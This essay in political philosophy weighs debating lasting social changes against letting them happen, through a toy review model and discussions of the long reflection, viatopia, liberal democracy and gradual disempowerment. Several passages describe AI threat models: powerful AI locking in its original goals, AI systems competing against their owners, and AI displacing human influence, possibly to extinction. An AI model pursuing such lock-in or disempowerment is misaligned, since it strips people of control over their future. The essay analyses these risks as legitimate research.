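Before the contraceptive pill spread through the United States, nobody knew what it would do to marriage, and by the time anyone could tell, the change would have been very hard to reverse. Someone can be glad of how things turned out and still object that the country took a large risk without examining it. If people can't know in advance whether a lasting change will be good or bad, they may do worse on average by letting it happen without debate.

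### What a review is worth

Suppose a town faces a change that will last 20 years. It is equally likely to make life better or worse by half a point of well-being a year, so it is worth +10 or −10 in total, and its expected value is 0. If the town reviews such changes first, and its reviews stop 70 per cent of the bad ones but also 10 per cent of the good ones, the expected value rises to 3:

$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 10 = 4.5 - 1.5 = 3$$

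This assumes that the review takes no time and that any bad change the town allows is permanent. In the table, a review instead delays the change, so the town gets fewer years of it, and residents may be able to undo a bad change after living with it for a while.

| When residents can undo a bad change | No review | Instant review | Two-year review | Ten-year review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not within the 20 years | 0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
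| After 10 years | 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| After 4 years | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.75 | 1.95 |

If residents can't undo a bad change, even a ten-year review is better than none. If they can undo it after four years, an instant review adds only 0.2 points, and a two-year review is worse than none. In the commuter town, residents who dislike the new life can bring the trains back if the council keeps the rails for a few years after the last train, but not if it sells the land for housing.

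With these error rates, even an instant review of irreversible changes does more harm than good if more than seven in eight would have turned out well. Hayek, who thought majorities would block most progress, would have doubted that a public debate stops only 10 per cent of good changes.

The review is more useful when a bad change would do much more harm than a good change would do good. Suppose 99 changes in 100 are worth +10 and the other is worth −1,000, because it ruins the society that adopts it. The same instant review then adds about 6 points on average. Philosophers who write about the very long-term future mostly have rare, ruinous changes like this one in mind.

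All this is a good reason to debate lasting changes, but it doesn't show that unchosen change harms people whichever way it goes. Suppose 200 towns undergo the change in the original example without choosing it, and 100 of them gain 10 points. A review would have made no difference to 90 of those 100 towns and would have prevented the gain in the other ten. On average, the 100 towns were one point better off than they would have been with a review.

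Their residents ran a risk and might resent it, as passengers might resent a drunk driver even though they got home safely. If running a risk is itself a harm, the debating towns suffered some of that harm too, because a quarter of the changes that pass the review are bad, compared with half of unreviewed changes.

### Judging a change with the values it produced

The bottom row of the table depends on residents recognising a bad change after four years, but they may not if the change has altered what they care about. For example, the commuters might score the lonely version of home working at −10, while people who have lived that way for three years score it at +4. The rails would still be there and the trains could run next week, but nobody would vote for them, so the change would last as long as an irreversible one.

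*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI might erode human influence over society, discusses the same difficulty with culture, which shapes the preferences people use to judge it. It gives the example of the modern Western idea that individuality and freedom are central to a good life, which many earlier cultures would have found wrong or incomprehensible. The paper maintains that it is still possible to study how cultures affect people's welfare. That seems right for hunger and disease, which people with almost any values would consider bad, but it is harder to judge whether people are better off with more convenience and less company, because the answer depends more on their values.

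One precaution is to write the old standards down. Chin and colleagues suggest that people record their personal goals before they start using AI heavily, and later review them without its help, because a drift in values can feel like an authentic change in preferences. A town could similarly decide before a change what it would count as failure, such as half the clubs closing. Fifteen years later, residents could use the record to see what their younger selves would have thought, but not to settle who was right. For example, an Indian village that recorded its standards before cable television arrived might have listed wives' obedience among them.

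Institutions can also lock in a change, making it very hard to reverse. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, discuss path dependence, the way past decisions constrain later ones. For example, the American constitution still limits what Americans can decide, and an elite that extracts wealth from a country often gains the political power to keep doing so. They report two worries about stronger forms of lock-in. AI surveillance and longer lifespans might keep a dictator in power for a very long time, or a very powerful AI system might keep whatever goals it started with.

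Schmidt and Barrett recommend making institutions better at improving themselves, for example by experimenting and learning from the results. They prefer this to designing ideal institutions for the distant future, because nobody can predict that future well enough. In the table's terms, they would move changes down a row rather than rely on getting the review right.

### Ten thousand years of reflection

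The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord want humanity to spend a long time reviewing its largest decisions, in a period they call the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's early descriptions of it from interviews. People would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero. Then perhaps ten billion of them would spend 10,000 years or so working out what is really valuable, before attempting anything as vast and permanent as settling other star systems.

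MacAskill's main reason for delaying to reflect is that people have often been confident about morality and badly wrong. Aristotle thought hard about how to live and still defended slavery, and MacAskill expects future generations to find mistakes of that size in our own beliefs. He also thinks we would lose very little by waiting. If civilisation could last a billion years, 10,000 years is only 0.001 per cent of that. This makes sense if we add up the value of the whole future, but someone born in the three-hundredth year of the reflection would never get whatever the delay had postponed.

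He says that telling a capable AI system to find out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". He would let AI systems offer arguments but leave the judgement to humans, at least for a long time.

The researcher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, criticises the related argument that preventing extinction is important because it lets our descendants decide what to do. He points out that if careful and modest people end up in charge, they will already have avoided most of the bad futures. The greater danger is that events pass a point of no return before such people have any control. MacAskill could accept this as a reason to prevent early lock-in, but it also means that planning to reflect later is least useful against this greater danger.

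Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, objects that irreversible change is ordinary. Within a few decades, everyday choices add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. While preventing a nuclear war takes some international cooperation, preventing all such changes for centuries would take a world government that intruded on almost everything people do.

Hanson also thinks the pause would change the people in it. After several centuries, many would see a static world of philosophical discussion as the proper way to live. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going, perhaps forever. The pause would then have locked in values that nobody chose at the start.

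Ord proposes something more limited than a freeze. In passages from his book *The Precipice* that Hanson quotes, Ord asks for enough confidence about the broad direction before each bold step that might be irreversible, such as genetically improving human biology. He would also prefer a minimal set of binding international rules over a world government. This largely answers the objection about intrusion. But if everyday change continues, people's values will keep drifting. After 10,000 years of new gadgets and fashions, the reflection will only partly explain the values of the people who reach its conclusions.

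Other critics doubt that the reflection could begin. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asks whether people could remove the risk of extinction without first making momentous and irreversible decisions, such as creating a global government. The reflection was supposed to come before such decisions. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* concludes that safety and keeping options open compete throughout, so it may be a mistake to picture one stage for safety and a later one for reflection.

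People might also reason badly during the pause. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, another critique, raises the concern that limits on physical progress would weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. This is plausible if Dewey was right that people rethink their values when those values fail in new situations. A society without new situations would have less reason to rethink its values. *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that humans are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad. If so, extra time would help only if they could also correct the faults in their reasoning.

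In the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a defender of MacAskill and Ord replies that the dispute is really about values, since Hanson has no strong wish to make the future good by present standards. This reply doesn't address Hanson's doubts about whether the plan could work. It also fits less well with his later writing on cultural drift, where he says that people have reason to preserve what they value.

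### Viatopia

MacAskill has since proposed a more general aim. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines a viatopia as an intermediate state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares it to a good education for a teenager who hasn't chosen a career. The long reflection is one possible viatopia.

He contrasts this with solving urgent problems one at a time and with designing an ideal society, which has usually produced ideals that later generations found horrible. A viatopia would have things useful for almost any goal, including wealth, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible and organise collective deliberation so that better arguments win in the long run.

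MacAskill adds that a viatopia should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. This is in tension with keeping options open. A society would have to lock in its way of making decisions while leaving almost everything else open to change, and people may later discover that this way of making decisions was the mistake. He presents the list as provisional.

Both proposals give deliberation an important role mainly because it improves the chance of a good future. If a society drifted by luck into a near-best future and stayed there, MacAskill's argument would give no reason to think anyone had been harmed.

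### Leaving the competition to machines

A society that stops to think may lose out to one that doesn't, as foragers lost out to farmers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposes letting competition continue while preventing it from determining what people end up valuing.

He imagines Alice and Bob, who disagree and are competing for influence. They could agree to stop, but they would have to give up economic growth as well as fighting, since growth might give one of them an advantage later. Instead, each could have an AI system that earns money for its owner and protects them. Alice and Bob could then take years to think and talk. Once they knew what they wanted, they would tell their systems how to use the accumulated resources.

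The plan depends on AI systems that reliably do what their owners intend, and Christiano regards building them as one step towards it. If machines came to compete with their owners, matters would be worse, because the values that survived would be those the most capable systems happened to pursue. In the meantime, he would like most people to go on living recognisable human lives and to change themselves gradually.

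He admits that persuasion is hard to separate from deliberation. Alice needs to hear Bob's arguments to think well, but the same conversation gives Bob a chance to manipulate her. Bargaining is also hard to postpone. While neither knows who will end up stronger, both have a reason to promise fair treatment. Alice loses that reason if her system gains most of the wealth before they finish talking.

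The programmer Wei Dai has a more basic objection. He suspects that people argue as carefully as they do partly because societies with good habits of thought outcompeted the others. Without that competition, the habits might decay, and people with secure wealth could believe nonsense for ever. Dai guessed that poor deliberation might lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10 per cent from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent from failures that are harder to avoid. Neither has data to support these numbers.

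### Markets and elections

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib think advocates of such proposals underrate the institutions that rich democracies already have. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they argue that markets under democratic government are the best way to manage the far future. They compare today's pessimists to Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial society and predicted a crisis. In their account, markets adjusted, voters created welfare states, and wages rose far above the levels of Marx's time, though nobody planned the details or could have planned them.

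Goldstein and Salib's most relevant argument is that voters can correct errors without knowing in advance which policy is best. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge. This is an alternative to the long reflection because it relies on reversing mistakes quickly instead of reviewing everything first. Goldstein and Salib think it will become more valuable as the future becomes harder to predict and mistakes become easier to lock in.

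They accept that elections would need new rules if AI systems had votes, because anyone who could buy enough computing power could produce thousands of loyal voters. They suggest limiting the AI systems' combined share of the vote, among other possible remedies.

Goldstein and Salib respond to an argument by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that advanced AI could lock in a set of values indefinitely. That argument assumes a single institution with unchallenged military and economic dominance. Goldstein and Salib point out that no such institution has ever existed, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights help to prevent one, so lock-in depends on politics as well as technology. Their response is less reassuring if one company or government gets far ahead of everyone else before voters respond.

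They offer three readings of the long reflection and find problems with all of them. If it is a real pause, it would have to block growth, because an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year is about 370 times as large after 200 years, and growth on that scale transforms a society. If it allows growth, it may be no more than what liberal societies have been doing for centuries. If AI systems do the reflecting, people must either obey conclusions they find strange or remain free to ignore them. MacAskill avoids the last problem because he rejects handing the decision to AI. He could answer the other two by restricting only a few irreversible steps, but he would then need to say what the long reflection adds to ordinary democratic politics.

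Goldstein and Salib raise a different objection to viatopia. They note that MacAskill's formal definition requires a society's expected value to be at least half that of a guaranteed best outcome. Suppose a small group could seize power with a 20 per cent chance of creating such a society, while democracy would certainly reach 45 per cent of the best outcome. The coup has an expected value of only 10 per cent of the best outcome, yet it offers the only chance of meeting the definition. This objection applies only to someone who wants to maximise the chance of meeting the definition. A supporter of viatopia can treat it as a goal and still take account of the odds of reaching it.

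Value change is a greater problem for Goldstein and Salib's argument. They measure social welfare mainly by how well people satisfy their preferences, and they say that lock-in need not be very bad by that measure. But a technology can make people want whatever it supplies, and voters who have come to prefer convenience won't notice anything going badly. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that lock-in would be more worrying if welfare consists of particular goods such as friendship, which the lonely version of the town has lost.

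### Losing influence while staying rich

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken the pressures Goldstein and Salib rely on. They think economies, states and cultures mostly serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work. For over a century, American workers have received about 60 per cent of national income, which they then spend as consumers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

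If AI systems do most of this work more cheaply, firms that insist on human decisions will lose business to firms that don't, and states will face similar pressure from rival states. This can happen without any AI system plotting against people. People might try to protect themselves through politics, but companies that have grown rich from AI could use their money to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment, and they think it could become irreversible and might even end in human extinction.

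They distinguish extreme disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. Their example is Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more elaborate art and share it more widely than before, but have little influence over the states around them.

Relative disempowerment resembles the drifting town whose life improved, and Kulveit and colleagues judge it differently in culture and in the economy. They call the cultural version "not obviously bad in and of itself", but worry that people would be less able to resist harmful ideas later, which is an argument from risk. They go further about the economy, saying that losing the ability to direct resources would be an enormous loss even if living standards never fell below today's.

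This comes close to a harm that doesn't depend on the direction of change, but the harm is losing influence over the future, which has little to do with whether people debated the change. A society could debate carefully and then vote away its influence by handing every decision to machines. The drifting town held no debate, but its council can still change the town's course.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes losing influence from losing every realistic means of getting it back. Permanent disempowerment requires both. The paper also says that deciding which forms of influence matter is a moral judgement. A population might reasonably be happy to lose control of electricity prices while keeping control of its laws.

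Later work describes how societies might lose their collective goals in particular. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that once AI systems allocate resources quickly, institutions start to see human deliberation as an expensive delay and rationally cut it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, cites a forecast by Krook that people will let AI systems run society without ever challenging them. There is little direct evidence yet for or against these theories about the future.

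Chin and colleagues give a more familiar example. Companies have begun to use AI systems to draw up their strategies. These systems tend to favour things easily measured over a short period, such as revenue and market share. A firm that keeps accepting their recommendations may move away from what its members care about "without any single decision being clearly wrong". Chin and colleagues would let AI help set small operational goals that people can check, but have it only supply analysis when a group decides its larger aims.

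They also describe groups that can set goals but not reset them, which is the more worrying failure for a society that has drifted. Any group will sometimes adopt a bad goal without much thought. Under their definition, the group remains in control if its members can later agree on a better goal and achieve it.

People can lose influence even if their values remain their own. Sharma and colleagues studied disempowerment in conversations with a chatbot, which they distinguish from the structural disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In the structural kind, institutions come to need people less, so people have fewer ways to act on their values within those institutions. A woman may know exactly how she thinks her country should use its wealth but have no job, vote or purchase through which she can influence the decision.

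Goldstein and Salib reply that hungry voters would demand redistribution, and that whoever receives the money decides what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI to an oil state that can ignore its citizens. Goldstein and Salib say this comparison fails because a typical oil state owns the oil and sells it abroad, while private AI owners could refuse to pay their taxes. They cite Norway, which has great oil wealth and a government that still responds to voters.

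The reply is convincing about consumption and less so about force. A tax strike works if the government can't just take what it wants. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace many police officers and soldiers, and a government with machines to enforce its orders would have less to fear from owners who refused to pay. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and people ran all of them. It shows that wealth from sources other than labour need not corrupt a democracy, but it doesn't show that a democracy could survive if the government no longer needed its citizens' cooperation.

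### Slowing AI for safety or for debate

In his essay on viatopia, MacAskill asks whether society should speed up AI to cure diseases and create wealth, or slow it down and invest in "increased wisdom, security, and ability to coordinate". Those aims could justify different kinds of delay. A slowdown for security gives engineers time to make systems reliable and governments time to prepare for misuse. A company or regulator could end it without consulting the public, once tests showed that the danger had passed. If the aim is wisdom, people need time to work out what they want the technology to do to their society, and no test could show that they had finished.

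Delaying an AI system could allow time both to make it safe and to debate whether people want it, but only if somebody organises the debate. A government that spent a year making the system perfectly safe and then released it might prevent a catastrophe, but it would not have given people a say in whether the system should change how everyone lives.
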